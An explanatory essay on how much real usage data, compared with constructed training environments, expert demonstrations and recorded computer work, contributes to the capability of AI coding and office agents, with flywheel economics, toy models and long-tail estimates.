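# How much real usage data contributes to the capability of frontier AI agents

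## What is being asked, and how an agent is trained

An AI agent is a language model that can act on a computer. Someone gives it an instruction, and it runs a command, edits a file or clicks a button, then reads the result and uses it to choose its next action. It repeats this until it stops. OpenAI, Anthropic, Google and others sell agents, largely for programming and office work. These agents have improved quickly, and people in the industry disagree about how much of the improvement comes from customers using them.

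Every deployed agent produces usage data, which records what users asked for, what the agent did and how the users reacted. A developer can train the next version on this data. It can also train on purpose-made material, such as practice tasks with automatic scoring, or on recordings of skilled people at work. Some people think usage data gives a developer a lead that grows with each deployment, while others think agents learn most of their capability from the purpose-made material.

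The answer affects who decides what agents become good at. If agents gain skill mainly from use, they improve at whatever customers bring to them, and a company with many customers is hard to catch. If they gain it mainly from constructed tasks, developers choose what they learn. A newcomer with money but few users can compete, and a developer worried about some ability can, at least in principle, decline to build the tasks that teach it.

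Developers disclose very little about how much usage data contributes to capability. EU law requires them to publish a summary of their training data, which lists user data and synthetic data (data that AI models generate) separately, according to the European Commission's *General FAQ*. OpenAI's *Public Summary of Training Content for GPT-6 Astra* (2026) lists interactions from ChatGPT and the coding agent Codex, synthetic data, and data that experienced professionals created to represent office work. For Claude Opus 5, Anthropic's *Public Summary of Training Content* (2026) lists synthetic data, chats and coding sessions from users who allow it, and possibly data from employees' use of internal models. Neither company gives an amount for any of these, so outsiders have to infer the proportions. *GPAI Training Transparency*, in which the research group AIAL grades the EU summaries from A+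 to F, gives both documents a D+ for usefulness.

### The agent and its trace

A developer might tell a coding agent, "the date test has been failing since yesterday, can you fix it?" The agent runs the test and reads the error. It searches the code for the function named in the error, opens the file, changes two lines and runs the test again. The test passes and the agent reports back. The step-by-step record of this attempt is a trace. Engineers call an attempt a rollout when the model making it is in training.

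The Cursor Research Team (2026), in *Composer 2 Technical Report*, put this in general form. Cursor makes a code editor with a built-in agent, Composer. Given a prompt $x$, the agent takes actions $a_1, \ldots, a_T$; each action calls one or more tools and gets a response $y_i$. The model draws each action from a probability distribution

$$a_i \sim \pi_\theta(\,\cdot \mid x, h_i)$$

where $h_i$ is the history so far, that is, every pair $(a_j, y_j)$ with $j < i$, and $\theta$ stands for the model's weights, the numbers that training adjusts. The next action depends on the instruction and on everything the agent has done and seen so far. Training changes $\theta$ so that good actions become more likely. The formula also hints at why long tasks are hard: a mistake at step 3 stays in the history on which every later step depends.

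### Which data can enter at each stage

In pretraining, the first stage, the model learns to predict the next token (a word or a piece of one) across an enormous body of web pages, books and code. A developer could add agent traces here, but *Priming Base Models for Agentic Post-Training* (Singhal, Jennings and colleagues, 2026) reports that pretraining collections usually contain almost none. One obstacle is that pretraining typically shows the model 4,000 to 8,000 tokens at a time, and an agent's trace can run far longer. The other is that pretraining normally teaches the model to predict every token in a document, and it is unclear whether an agent should learn to predict the output of its own tools.

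Many developers now add a second stage, midtraining, for long documents. Singhal and colleagues at the chipmaker NVIDIA use up to 500 billion tokens in this stage, with documents of up to 256,000 tokens, enough for many whole code repositories. About 41% of the mixture is code changes from public projects, along with any discussion of them. Whole repositories make up 20%, repeated pretraining text another 20%, and agent traces, which Singhal and colleagues describe as synthetic, 10%. Most of the mixture is a public record of how programmers work, which any developer can download, rather than usage data or data made for training.

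In supervised fine-tuning, the model learns to reproduce chosen examples, which for agents are whole traces, so the choice of examples matters a lot. In rejection sampling, a common way to choose them, a model attempts a task many times, a grader scores the attempts, and the developer discards the bad ones. The Chinese company MiniMax built its fine-tuning set this way, according to *The MiniMax-M2 Series* (2026). The recipe in *Orchard* (2026), an open-source framework for training agents, starts with selected traces from a different "teacher" model.

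Fine-tuning can use almost any trace, including a session whose user kept the result or a paid expert's solution. The model can learn from a single good example, without failures to compare it with. Barber and Denain, who interviewed 18 people at AI labs and their suppliers for the research organisation Epoch AI, conclude that fine-tuning is more practical where good traces are easy to produce and a reliable grader is hard to build. However, Singhal and colleagues have seen very long fine-tuning reduce what a model later gains from reinforcement learning.

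Reinforcement learning trains the model on scores instead of examples to copy. The model attempts a task, a grader scores the attempt, and an update makes the behaviour in higher-scoring attempts more likely. In an example from Barber and Denain, much like the date test, the environment is a code repository at one saved state, with an operating system and tools. The task is to make the failing tests pass, and the grader runs the tests. Because the environment resets, the model can try to fix the same bug 64 times, and the training algorithm compares the attempts. If all the attempts fail or all succeed, the model learns nothing from the comparison. Several interviewees therefore wanted tasks that the model already solves at least 2 or 3% of the time.

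That requirement is one reason the stages come in this order. *Orchard* trained a small model to operate graphical interfaces using reinforcement learning, once with fine-tuning first and once without. The fine-tuned model had the higher success rate throughout.

The stages also differ in whose behaviour the data shows. On-policy data comes from the model being trained, while off-policy data comes from an older version of it, a different model or a person. Off-policy data works well for fine-tuning but poorly for reinforcement learning, because each update is meant to correct what the current model tends to do, and a score for another model's actions is weak evidence about that. Cursor's *Composer 2 Technical Report* describes reducing this problem by loading new weights in the middle of a rollout, so that its later steps come from a more recent version of the model.

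Usage logs are on-policy when they are collected and become off-policy once the model changes. OpenAI's summary states that the company trained GPT-6 Astra on interactions with its products, but not on interactions with Astra itself. Read literally, this means that all the usage data in Astra's training was off-policy.

Developers can use logs before they go stale. *Improving Composer through real-time RL*, by Jackson, Trapani and colleagues, describes how Cursor collects users' responses to the current version of Composer, converts them into rewards, and can release an updated version about every five hours. Usage data then feeds directly into reinforcement learning, with users' responses replacing the grader. Even so, Jackson and colleagues call simulated environments the primary way of training coding models.

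### Four sources, one failing test

Usage data, constructed environments, expert demonstrations and recorded computer work are easy to confuse, partly because all four can end up as traces. But they contain quite different information about the date test.

In usage data, the date test would appear as a session log. *SWE-chat* (Baumann, Padmakumar and colleagues, 2026) collected almost 18,000 such logs from open-source developers who had opted in. Each log contains the user's prompts, the agent's tool calls and their results, the edits, and the final code the user saved, with each line attributed to human or agent. For the date test, a log might show the vague request, a wrong first guess, the user's irritated "no, it's the time zone", and the two lines the user saved. It would not include a score, so an AI developer who wants one has to infer it from implicit feedback, such as the user keeping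 the edit.

Commercial logs are similar. Anthropic counts the entire related conversation as data it may use. GitHub lists the outputs that Copilot users accept or modify, the code around the cursor, file names and thumbs-up ratings. Both companies exclude a large group of customers. GitHub's *Updates to our Privacy Statement and Terms of Service* (2026) exempts Copilot's business and enterprise users, and Anthropic's *Updates to Consumer Terms and Privacy Policy* (2025) exempts workplace accounts and software that connects to Claude directly. These exempt customers presumably do much of the longest and most valuable professional work.

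A constructed environment contains no behaviour until a model acts in it. For the date test, it would hold the broken repository, the instruction and the tests. The bug might be real, or a program might have planted it, which would make the task synthetic. Developers now spend heavily on environments, which let them generate fresh on-policy attempts, each with a score, whenever they like.

For an expert demonstration, a company pays a skilled engineer to fix the date test and records the steps. Barber and Denain's interviewees use the term "gold trajectories" for successful solutions that a person has verified. Such a record shows one competent way to fix the test. It is off-policy and probably contains few of the mistakes that this particular model makes, so it offers little practice in recovering from them.

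Recordings of ordinary computer work involve no agent and no assignment. Software captures an engineer's screen, mouse and keyboard during a normal day, in which the engineer might fix the date test between messaging a colleague and checking the calendar. The Next Web's *Meta is installing tracking software on employees’ computers to capture mouse movements* described a programme of this kind for training agents, which also took occasional screenshots. Business Standard's *Meta tried to turn employee activity into AI data. The plan backfired* (2026) reported that Meta later suspended the programme after staff protests and an internal leak. Such recordings don't mark where a task begins or what its goal was, but they include work that nobody has yet thought of handing to an agent.

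The boundaries are not always clear. When Anthropic's employees use an unreleased model, their sessions are usage data, though no customers are involved. Barber and Denain observe that a company like Cursor can turn user data into training tasks. The idea for a task then comes from a usage log, but the model learns by training in the environment, so it is debatable whether to credit the usage data or the environment.

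### Three claims about usage data

"Usage data matters" can mean several things. The most modest is that usage data improves a product, and there is direct evidence for this. GitHub reports higher acceptance rates in multiple programming languages after it began training on Microsoft employees' interactions. Jackson and colleagues tested an updated Composer on live users and found that the agent's edits stayed in the code 2.28% more often.

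A stronger claim is that usage data improves general agentic skill, including on tasks and settings that the logs do not cover. Anthropic came close to claiming this in 2025, when it told users that their data would help future models with "skills like coding, analysis, and reasoning".

The most ambitious claim is that the gains compound. Use yields data, the data improves the model, and the better model attracts more use. This loop is usually called a data flywheel. *Continual Learning*, from the venture capital firm Sequoia Capital, presents the idea as agents that get "better with every use".

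Evidence for the product claim is not evidence for the other two. A model can raise its acceptance rate by learning that the users of one editor like small changes and short explanations. That is worth money, but it may not help the model fix any bug it couldn't fix before. The updated Composer was also about 10% faster, which could please users by itself. A gain in general skill wouldn't show that gains compound either, because the second million sessions might mostly repeat the first. A flywheel requires that later rounds of data keep improving the model, and that the improvement bring in users who would otherwise have gone elsewhere.

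### Long tasks and marginal value

The claim about general skill matters most for long-horizon tasks, which take many dependent steps and typically hours or days of a skilled person's work. Moving the whole application to a new database might be such a task, but fixing the date test is not.

Logs of such work seem to be scarce. Jackson and colleagues write that most interactions with Composer are still relatively short. In the sessions that Baumann and colleagues collected, even the 99.9th-percentile turn (the agent's work after one prompt) lasts just under an hour. Agents work faster than people, so an hour of agent time may cover much more than an hour of human work. A session can also contain many turns, but the user steers between them, so it is hard to tell how much of the long-range planning the agent did.

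Both sides need to know the marginal value of usage data, which is how much adding it improves capability when everything else, including compute, stays fixed. A rise in scores after training on logs does not measure this, because almost any extra training might have raised them.

Singhal and colleagues ran a proper comparison, though with synthetic traces. They midtrained one model twice, each time for 100 billion tokens, once with agent traces in the mixture and once without, then fine-tuned both versions identically. On SWE-bench Verified, a set of real bugs from open-source projects, the version with traces solved 63.5% and the version without solved 60.5%. The marginal value of the traces was therefore three percentage points for that model and that quantity of traces.

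Their result on long tasks is harder to interpret. Midtraining raised a larger model's score on DeepSWE, a benchmark of long-horizon programming, from 11.7% to 15.7%, but the comparison was with the same model without any midtraining. The gain could have come from the traces, the repositories or the 280 billion tokens of additional training. To measure the marginal value of usage data for long-horizon skill, someone would have to run the two-version experiment with users' sessions in place of the synthetic traces, and score both versions on a benchmark like DeepSWE.

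## The case that usage data compounds

Without such an experiment, people who believe in the flywheel argue from the way usage data arises. Van Hautte (2024), a co-founder of the HR software company TechWolf, gave an early version of the argument in *The race for human-AI interaction usage data is on*, when usage data was mostly chat. He observed that rivals copied each technical breakthrough within months, and that huge budgets had not given anyone a lasting lead. The leading developers had also used up most of the suitable public text, which left people's conversations with the models. He compared this with Google's search engine, which got ahead with a clever ranking algorithm and public data, then stayed ahead by learning from its users' searches. He thought AI could become a near-monopoly in the same way, but admitted that no company had yet made the loop work well.

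### Real users, real work

The argument is stronger for agents. Jackson and colleagues think that simulated environments work very well for code, but they find users hard to simulate. An environment can reproduce the repository with the failing date test exactly, but not the developer who asked for the fix, who may phrase the request badly or lose patience halfway through. An AI developer can train a second model to play the user, but that model will get some things wrong, and the agent will then learn to please a user who differs from real ones. Real sessions avoid this modelling error because they involve real users.

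Simulating even the user's computer takes work. In Sequoia Capital's *How Cursor Trained Composer on Fireworks*, Federico Cassano of Cursor says that a practice environment has to resemble a user's machine as closely as possible, partly because the model can sometimes detect that it is in a simulated one. It is unclear how much this matters. In *AI researchers debate how close we are to recursive self-improvement* (Patel, 2026), Beren Millidge, chief technology officer of the AI company Zyphra, says that a persistent gap between simulation and reality could leave AI superb at whatever people put into its training environments and disappointing elsewhere. Millidge thinks this is unlikely because models trained with reinforcement learning already generalise to some extent.

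Agent sessions also contain better evidence of success than chats do. A chatbot company can't tell whether a user who closes the window was satisfied. *The Coding Agent Data Deal* points out that coding logs usually contain test results and error messages, and that users come back to complain if something doesn't work. Agents also make tests easier to write, so people now write them for hobby projects that would never have had any, and a session with tests is more useful as training data. If that is right, better agents produce both more data and more informative data.

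Usage data grows with adoption, and the users who produce it pay for the product. *Improving Cursor Tab with online RL*, by Jackson, Kravtsov and Jain, reports that Cursor's autocomplete model, Tab, handles over 400 million requests a day. Cursor can see which suggestions users accept. Jackson and colleagues also describe 10- to 100-fold increases in the use of coding models generally.

Rivals can't easily buy equivalent usage data. Hagiu and Wright's *Is knowledge power?* gives the example of x.ai, whose software agent arranged meetings by email. Its founder, Dennis Mortensen, said that Google had no relevant data at all despite its enormous stores of calendar entries and emails, because none of it showed how a person responds when an agent proposes a time. The only way to get that data was to put an agent in front of people. The same is true of data on how developers respond to a coding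 agent, but coding agents usually leave a full transcript on the user's own machine. *The Coding Agent Data Deal* suggests that users could pool these transcripts and sell them to AI companies. The leader's exclusive access to the data therefore depends partly on nobody organising such a market.

### What Anthropic asked its users for

On 28 August 2025, Anthropic began asking people on its Free, Pro and Max plans to let it train on their chats and coding sessions, including those in its coding agent, Claude Code. Existing users had until 8 October to decide. If a user agreed, Anthropic could train only on new or resumed sessions, and it would keep them for five years instead of 30 days.

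The exemption for commercial customers covers Claude for Work, Claude for Government, Claude for Education, and anyone using the API (the interface for other companies' software), whether directly or through Amazon's or Google's cloud. Anthropic's *Updates to our Privacy Policy* (2026) shows that consumers still had the choice in July 2026.

Anthropic told users that their data would lead to "better models for all users", but its explanation of why coding sessions help is more modest. According to Feedbagel's *Anthropic Updates Consumer Terms to Allow User Data for AI Model Training*, the company said that a debugging session offers "valuable signals that help improve future models on similar coding tasks". Improvement on similar tasks is a good reason to collect the data, but it is a weaker claim than improvement in general skill, and weaker still than a loop that compounds.

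Anthropic keeps sessions for five years but replaces its models much more often, so most of the stored sessions will be off-policy, and better suited to fine-tuning or suggesting tasks than to reinforcement learning.

### The "era of experience"

Believers in usage data can also cite Silver and Sutton (2025), two of the best-known researchers in reinforcement learning. *Welcome to the Era of Experience* argues that AI developers have nearly exhausted the human-written data that can still improve a strong model. Silver and Sutton say further progress requires data that improves as the agent does, and they expect agents to produce it by acting and observing the results. They write that any fixed procedure for generating synthetic data "will quickly become outstripped".

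Silver and Sutton's argument supports constructed environments at least as well as it supports the flywheel. Their main example is AlphaProof, a Google DeepMind system that reached medal standard at the International Mathematical Olympiad. It started from about 100,000 formal proofs written by mathematicians, then generated 100 million more by working with a program that checks proofs. The proof checker is an environment with a very good grader, and the process involved no customers.

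Silver and Sutton still give users a role. They want rewards to come from what actually happened, because an agent that learns from a rater's opinion of its plan can't discover anything the rater fails to appreciate. A person's report can meet this standard if it describes a consequence, such as how a cake made from the agent's recipe tasted. By the same reasoning, a programmer who has run the repaired code for a week is a better source of reward than one who glances at it and clicks a thumbs-up. Silver and Sutton also sketch a system in which users' satisfaction adjusts the goal while the agent learns mostly from other signals in its environment. They expect a small amount of human data to achieve a lot in such a system, which counts against the view that the developer with the most users must win.

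The two authors have since taken different routes. Silver founded Ineffable Intelligence, which trains agents purely in an environment, with no human data, according to its investors Huang and Lin in *Partnering with Ineffable Intelligence*. Sutton co-founded Oak Lab with Khurram Javed. In Sequoia Capital's *Why AI Models Stop Learning, and How to Start It Again*, the two call synthetic data "a big mistake" and argue that the world is far more complex than any simulator. Their objection is close to Cursor's worry about modelling error. But Sutton wants agents that keep learning as they act, and an archive of old sessions doesn't provide that.

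### When a lead in data lasts

Economists have studied the same loop in other products. Hagiu and Wright (2020), in *Data-enabled learning, network effects and competitive advantage*, model an incumbent and an entrant that compete for customers over an unlimited number of periods. The value of firm $i$'s product to a customer is

$$s_i + f_i\big(\min\{N_i, \bar N_i\}\big)$$

where $s_i$ is what the product would be worth without any customer data, $N_i$ is the number of periods in which the firm has sold, and $f_i$ converts that experience into extra value. Learning stops at $\bar N_i$, after which more data adds nothing. In each period, the whole market buys from whichever firm makes the better offer.

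The flywheel effect can be proved within the model if firms learn across users, so that one customer's data improves the product for everyone. A firm that wins one period then wins all the later ones, because its product keeps improving while its rival's does not.

However, the firm with more data need not win. An entrant that can learn more from each customer, for example through a better learning algorithm, has more to gain from attracting customers, so it can afford to sell at a loss for a while. Once both firms have learned all they can, the entrant wins if $s_E + f_E(\bar N_E) \ge s_I + f_I(\bar N_I)$, which no longer depends on the size of the incumbent's head start.

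The winner in this model keeps its customers forever, even though its product stops improving at $\bar N_i$. A company could therefore hold a permanent lead in the market for agents without its agents' skill compounding.

Firms can also use one customer's data to improve the product for that customer, as a smart thermostat learns one household's habits. This makes customers reluctant to leave but doesn't attract new ones. Coding companies want usage data partly for this kind of learning. For instance, Jackson and colleagues are exploring versions of Composer for particular organisations, whose coding habits differ from everyone else's.

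In *Is knowledge power?*, Hagiu and Wright conclude that customer data protects a firm only if it adds a lot of value, stays relevant, remains exclusive, has few substitutes and leads to improvements that are hard to copy. The condition about substitutes is the hardest for the flywheel to meet, since constructed environments are meant to substitute for usage data. In Boston University's *When Data Can Give You a Competitive Edge*, Hagiu says the belief that customer data makes a leader unbeatable is "usually wrong". Little of this rests on measurement, though, and the think tank ICLE notes that empirical studies of the effect are scarce.

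### How strong the loop has to be

A small model gives a sense of how strong the loop would have to be. Suppose an agent's quality $Q$ depends on usage data $D$, and the amount of data depends on quality:

$$Q = S\,D^{a}, \qquad D = U\,Q^{b}$$

$S$ covers everything else that makes the agent good, such as compute and constructed tasks. $U$ covers everything else that brings in data, such as price and brand. The exponent $a$ measures how much quality responds to data, and $b$ measures how much data responds to quality.

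Now suppose a developer improves its agent by 1% through better engineering. That brings in about $b$% more data, which improves the agent by a further $ab$%. The second improvement brings in data of its own, and so on. The total is

$$1 + ab + (ab)^2 + \cdots = \frac{1}{1-ab}$$

as long as $ab$ is below 1. If $ab$ is 1 or more, the sum has no limit and the loop runs away.

If $a = 0.1$ and $b = 2$, which are illustrative numbers and not estimates, the multiplier is 1.25. An agent that starts 10% better attracts 21% more data, which makes it another 1.9% better, and after all the later rounds its lead settles at about 12.7%. That gain is worthwhile but far from a runaway. With $a$ still at 0.1, a runaway would require $b$ to be at least 10, so that a 10% better agent would attract about 2.6 times as much data.

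The multiplier applies to a lasting advantage, such as better engineering, whereas the advantage from an earlier start shrinks over time when $ab$ is below 1. Suppose that data accumulates, that two developers differ only in that one starts a year earlier, and that they don't take customers from each other. With the same exponents, the leader has 2.4 times as much data at the end of the rival's first year, and an agent about 9% better. By the end of the rival's ninth year, the leader has only 14% more data and an agent 1.3% better.

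A believer in the flywheel should probably argue that the value of $b$ is too low. Customers can easily switch between similar agents, so a slightly better one might take most of the market. Hagiu and Wright's model is an extreme case, in which every customer switches at once. But $b$ can't stay that high, because the leader runs out of customers to win. A developer that goes from half of the market's data to all of it only doubles its data.

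### What doubling the data buys

Suppose an agent's error rate falls as data to the power −0.1. This exponent is also illustrative, and it matches the $a$ above if quality is the inverse of the error rate. Doubling the data multiplies the error rate by $2^{-0.1} \approx 0.93$, a cut of about 7%. Halving the error rate takes $2^{10}$, or about 1,000, times as much data. Jackson and colleagues describe use growing by a factor of 10 to 100. If all of that use became training data, errors would fall by 21% at the low end and 37% at the high end.

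Errors accumulate on long tasks. If every step carries the same small, independent chance of a fatal mistake, the length of task an agent can finish at a given success rate is inversely proportional to its error rate. Doubling the data would then lengthen the tasks by about 7%, and it would take a thousandfold increase in data to make them twice as long. This is only a rough guide, because real agents notice and repair some of their mistakes, but it suggests that increasing the volume of usage data alone would improve long-horizon skill slowly.

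Value to customers may rise unevenly as the error rate falls. Hagiu and Wright discuss driver-assistance systems, which reach 90% accuracy fairly quickly but need far more driving to gain the last few points, where most of the economic value lies. An agent might similarly be of little use for unattended work until it is very reliable. Near that threshold, a 7% cut in errors could win many customers, and $b$ could be high for a time.

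### The reply: better agents bring new kinds of work

Proponents of the flywheel view have a good answer to diminishing returns, which is that people give a more capable agent different work. The calculation assumes that each new session resembles the old ones, but someone who used to ask for a fix to the date test now asks for a new payment system. The developer's ten-millionth small bug fix may add almost nothing to the agent's capability, while its first thousand payment systems add a great deal. Returns still diminish for each kind of work, but the developer keeps getting data on new kinds, where returns are high.

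There are signs in the products that usage data compounds. Anthropic revised its privacy policy in July 2026 partly because Claude now carries out longer tasks and works inside other companies' apps, which gives Anthropic new kinds of data. This is consistent with Silver and Sutton's call for data that improves as the agent does.

However, this reply doesn't explain where a new ability first comes from. People don't give an agent two days of work until it can do a reasonable part of it, so the skill that makes a new kind of use possible must come from something other than logs of that use. It could come from shorter sessions, if what the agent learns there carries over, or from constructed tasks. Data from the new use would then refine an ability the agent already had. If several developers reach that ability within a few months of each other, they all start the new curve at nearly the same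 point.

### Where the loop can break

The loop also needs data to pass from the customer back into the model. Several things can stop this, including users refusing to share their data. *The Coding Agent Data Deal* advises almost everyone to opt out of training, although its author is enthusiastic about coding agents. As of January 2026, consumers apparently had no way to delete a single transcript from the servers behind Claude Code, OpenAI's Codex or Google's Gemini CLI, and a transcript can include private files that the agent happened to read. People with valuable or confidential code have the most reason to refuse, so the sessions left for training may over-represent hobby projects.

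Businesses are even more guarded. Anthropic's *Data retention practices for Covered Models* (2026) required customers who normally had nothing stored to accept 30 days of storage if they wanted to use its most capable models. The rule was meant to detect misuse and gave Anthropic no new right to train on the data. CX Today's *Anthropic Drops Data Retention Requirement for Mythos and Fable 5.1* reported that Anthropic dropped the requirement less than three months later, after enterprise customers objected. Companies that resist a month of storage for safety checks are unlikely to volunteer their sessions for training.

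In the small model with $a = 0.1$, a developer that loses 90% of its sessions loses only about 21% of its agent's quality, before any resulting loss of users. The same flat returns that weaken the flywheel also limit the harm when users refuse to share their data. The harm is greater if the missing sessions differ in kind from the rest. If businesses do most of the long, difficult work, exempting them removes the sessions that the reply to diminishing returns depends on. And if a better agent mainly attracts more businesses, it adds hardly any training data, so $b$ is close to zero.

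Weak signals reduce $a$ directly. Developers can also misread users' reactions, and *User Feedback in Human-LLM Dialogues* (2025) reports that training a chatbot to repeat responses that drew positive reactions and avoid those that drew negative ones can make it worse. Jackson and colleagues call their signal noisy and need large batches of sessions to make progress.

Slow retraining also weakens the loop because logs go stale, and Hagiu and Wright list fast-ageing data as one reason a leader loses its lead. Cursor's five-hour retraining cycle largely avoids this, but it relies on users responding quickly. Composer currently gets feedback within an hour of suggesting an edit, whereas Jackson and colleagues expect future agents to work for several hours before returning to the user. The feedback should then be clearer, because the user judges a finished piece of work, but there will be much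 less of it and it will arrive later.

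## The case that only real use covers rare situations

Usage data could be indispensable even if its gains never compound, because real work contains situations that nobody would think to put in a practice task. A date test might fail only on a machine set to Nepal's time zone, which is 5 hours and 45 minutes ahead of Greenwich. A customer might upload a spreadsheet from an accounting program whose maker went out of business, or a tool might print "success" without having done anything. Each of these situations, known collectively as the long tail, is very rare, but there are so many that an agent keeps running into them.

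NVIDIA's *Data for Agents* (2026) describes an agent that can't recover from a broken software call or an unfamiliar workflow as "an autocompleter with tools". NVIDIA proposes to fix this with synthetic data that covers failures and ways to recover from them, but supporters of usage data can reply that someone has to know a failure exists before generating examples of it.

### How often a sample misses a rare case

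Take a situation that occurs in one session in a million. If a developer tests its agent on 100,000 sessions with the same mix as real use, the chance that the situation comes up at all is

$$1-(1-10^{-6})^{100{,}000} \approx 9.5\%$$

A situation that occurs about once in a million sessions would appear about ten times in ten million real sessions. Invented tasks may be less likely than a test sample to include such a situation, because one that no task writer imagined can appear only by accident.

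One such situation hardly matters by itself, but 100,000 different ones, each occurring once in a million sessions, would together affect about one session in ten. The 100,000 test sessions would miss about 90,500 of these situations, while ten million real sessions would miss about five.

### Estimating what nobody has seen

A developer can't list the situations it has never seen, but it can estimate how often they will come up. Alan Turing and I. J. Good developed a way to do this while breaking German ciphers in the Second World War. If $N$ sessions include $N_1$ kinds of situation that occur exactly once, the Good-Turing estimate is

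$$P(\text{next session is of an unseen kind}) \approx \frac{N_1}{N}$$

If we remove one of the collected sessions at random and treat it as the next to arrive, its kind is missing from the rest only if that kind occurred exactly once. If $N_1$ of the $N$ sessions are the only ones of their kind, the chance of drawing one of them is $N_1/N$.

In the example, about 9,050 of the rare situations would occur exactly once in the 100,000 test sessions, which gives an estimate of 9%. That matches the true figure, since the 90,500 missed situations each have a one-in-a-million chance of coming next. After ten million sessions, only about 45 would have occurred exactly once, and the estimate would fall to about one in 220,000. The rare situations in real use presumably don't run out this quickly, because they also include some that occur once in a billion sessions.

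The estimate assumes that the next session comes from the same mix as the earlier ones, but the mix can shift. Anthropic's *Economic Index June 2026 report* (2026) shows that tax requests were eight times as common on 14 April, the day before the US filing deadline, as on an average day in May. A developer that samples one week in May will underestimate future tax work, while a full year of logs includes the April rush.

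The answer also depends heavily on what counts as a kind of situation. In *Learning curves*, Anthropic (2026) compared a million conversations from February 2026 with its earlier samples and found that almost all the tasks had appeared before. But its categories come from O\*NET, a US government catalogue of what people do at work, and they can be very broad. One of them, modifying software to correct errors, includes the date test in Nepal along with every other bug fix. If a kind instead means the exact wording of a request, nearly every long session is new. A useful definition would group situations that an agent can handle with the same knowledge and skill, but the published usage studies don't sort sessions that way.

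### Why long tasks meet more surprises

If each step of a task has an independent 1% chance of something unusual happening, the chance of at least one surprise in $n$ steps is $1-0.99^n$. That is about 10% for 10 steps, 63% for 100 steps and practically 100% for 1,000.

Real coding sessions fall across this whole range. *TraceLab* (2026) found that an agent takes around 8 steps to carry out one request, and that an average session has more than 9 requests. If each step had a 1% chance of a surprise, a single request would have about an 8% chance of including at least one, and an average session about a 50% chance. One session in a hundred has at least 137 requests, or roughly 1,100 steps, and would almost certainly include several surprises.

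An agent that recovers from a surprise can still finish the task. The table shows how many tasks an agent would finish if unrecovered surprises were the only cause of failure.

| Steps in the task | Never recovers | Recovers 90% of the time | Recovers 99% of the time |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 90% | 99% | 99.9% |
| 100 | 37% | 90% | 99% |
| 1,000 | under 0.01% | 37% | 90% |

If an agent meets a surprise on 1% of steps and recovers from nine in ten of them, it will look reliable on 100-step tasks but fail most 1,000-step ones. This is the best reason to think that rare situations matter more for long-horizon skill than for short requests. The 1% is only illustrative, though, and real surprises probably cluster, since a badly configured machine can cause trouble at every step. With clustering, more tasks would have no surprises at all, even if the average number per task stayed the same.

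### What people ask for

A few kinds of request dominate real use. In September 2025, Anthropic reported that the least common 80% of task categories made up only 12.7% of conversations on Claude.ai, its consumer product, and 10.5% of traffic through its API. In *Economic primitives*, Anthropic (2026) found over 3,000 tasks on Claude.ai, but the ten most common accounted for 24% of conversations, and fixing software errors alone accounted for 6%. OpenAI's *How people are using ChatGPT* reports that three-quarters of consumer conversations are about practical guidance, information or writing.

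None of this shows how much real use consists of very rare situations. To protect privacy, Anthropic leaves out any cluster of similar requests with fewer than 500 conversations. In a sample of a million conversations, that removes everything rarer than one in 2,000, so a one-in-a-million situation is 500 times too rare to appear. Outsiders can't apply the Good-Turing estimate to the published clusters, because the filter removes the rare cases that the formula counts.

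Baumann and colleagues sorted users' coding prompts into seven named purposes, such as debugging or writing tests, and 31.5% of prompts fitted none of them. Some of these may be unusual requests, but the classifier processed each prompt without its context, so many could be routine replies such as "yes, go on". The most common named purpose was understanding existing code, at 18.2%, ahead of creating new code at 12.1%. Benchmark tasks mostly require a finished patch, so they differ from real use even in the most common requests. A developer could correct that mismatch with a small sample of sessions.

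Benchmarks also neglect whole areas of work. Wang, Vijayvargiya and colleagues (2026), in *How Well Does Agent Development Reflect Real-World Work?*, used a language model to match tasks from 43 agent benchmarks to the O\*NET catalogue. The benchmarks covered 56.5% of the catalogue's work domains and focused heavily on programming. Management made up 1.4% of the examples and legal work 0.3%, although people do 88% of management work and 70% of legal work digitally. Wang and colleagues attribute this to convenience, because benchmark builders prefer tasks with clear instructions and results that are easy to check.

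Usage logs are also skewed toward computing work, though less than the benchmarks are. Computer and mathematical tasks make up about a third of Claude.ai conversations and nearly half of API traffic. Management accounts for 4% of Claude sessions and 7% of US jobs, according to Anthropic. The larger advantage of logs is their size. Legal work makes up 0.3% of the benchmark examples, or about 60, while 0.3% of ten million sessions would be 30,000. Developers' private practice tasks may be much broader than public benchmarks.

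Task writers can also draw on public records of real problems instead of imagining them. *Work Agents* (2026), a survey of agents for professional work, describes benchmarks that take their tasks from GitHub bug reports and from spreadsheet questions on user forums. People often post there because something odd has happened, so many rare situations are already public. Only usage data captures the problems that people have in private and never write up. *Work Agents* also notes that tasks in interactive environments are limited to what the environment supports and what a program can verify, so a strange forum question may still be hard to turn into a practice task.

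### Can a model learn from ten examples?

Logging a rare situation doesn't mean that the model learns to handle it, because the logs may not contain a successful attempt. If the current agent succeeds 5% of the time, ten logged sessions have a 40% chance of including at least one success. In an environment that can be reset, 64 attempts at the same situation would have a 96% chance.

The developer also has to find those ten sessions among ten million. Baumann and colleagues found that Claude Code's users interrupted the agent or pushed back on 50.2% of prompts, so a search for user complaints would return a large part of the log. In chatbot conversations, *User Feedback in Human-LLM Dialogues* likewise found feedback in more than half of users' later messages, and very little of it was positive. If the developer skips the search and trains on everything, the ten sessions make up a millionth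 of the data.

Logs of rare situations can still be useful for training. Users sometimes supply the solution, for instance by explaining that the old accounting program writes the day before the month, and fine-tuning can use that as an example. A developer can also build a practice task around a situation it finds in the logs. One occurrence may be enough for that, and three million sessions give a 95% chance of including a once-in-a-million situation at least once. By this reasoning, a developer benefits from having millions of sessions rather than thousands, but having 100 million gives it little advantage over a developer with ten million, except on even rarer situations.

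### Users bring what agents can already do

Logs record the work people choose to give an agent, which can differ a lot from the work they have. Suppose a situation arises in one of every 100,000 pieces of work, but people expect the agent to fail and hand over only one in fifty of those pieces. If they hand over everything else, ten million sessions will contain about two examples instead of 100. An agent's current capability therefore limits what its logs cover, leaving the least data on the work where it has the most to learn.

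Anthropic acknowledges that its own figures may overstate Claude's success rate across the full range of work, because customers choose their own tasks and may avoid those they expect to fail. In November 2025, Claude's success rate through the API was around 60% on tasks that would take a person less than an hour and roughly 45% on tasks of five hours or more, though Claude itself estimated both the success and the time. The research organisation METR also measures success against task length, but it gives every model the same fixed set of tasks.

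Usage data also misses people who give up. Baumann and colleagues used a language model to rate the success of sessions from 0 to 100, and the average was 73.2. They calculate that it would fall to 51.2 if users had abandoned a further 30% of sessions that the dataset missed. Anthropic found that people who had used Claude for at least six months had more successful conversations than newer users, but it could not observe people who had signed up at the same time and since left.

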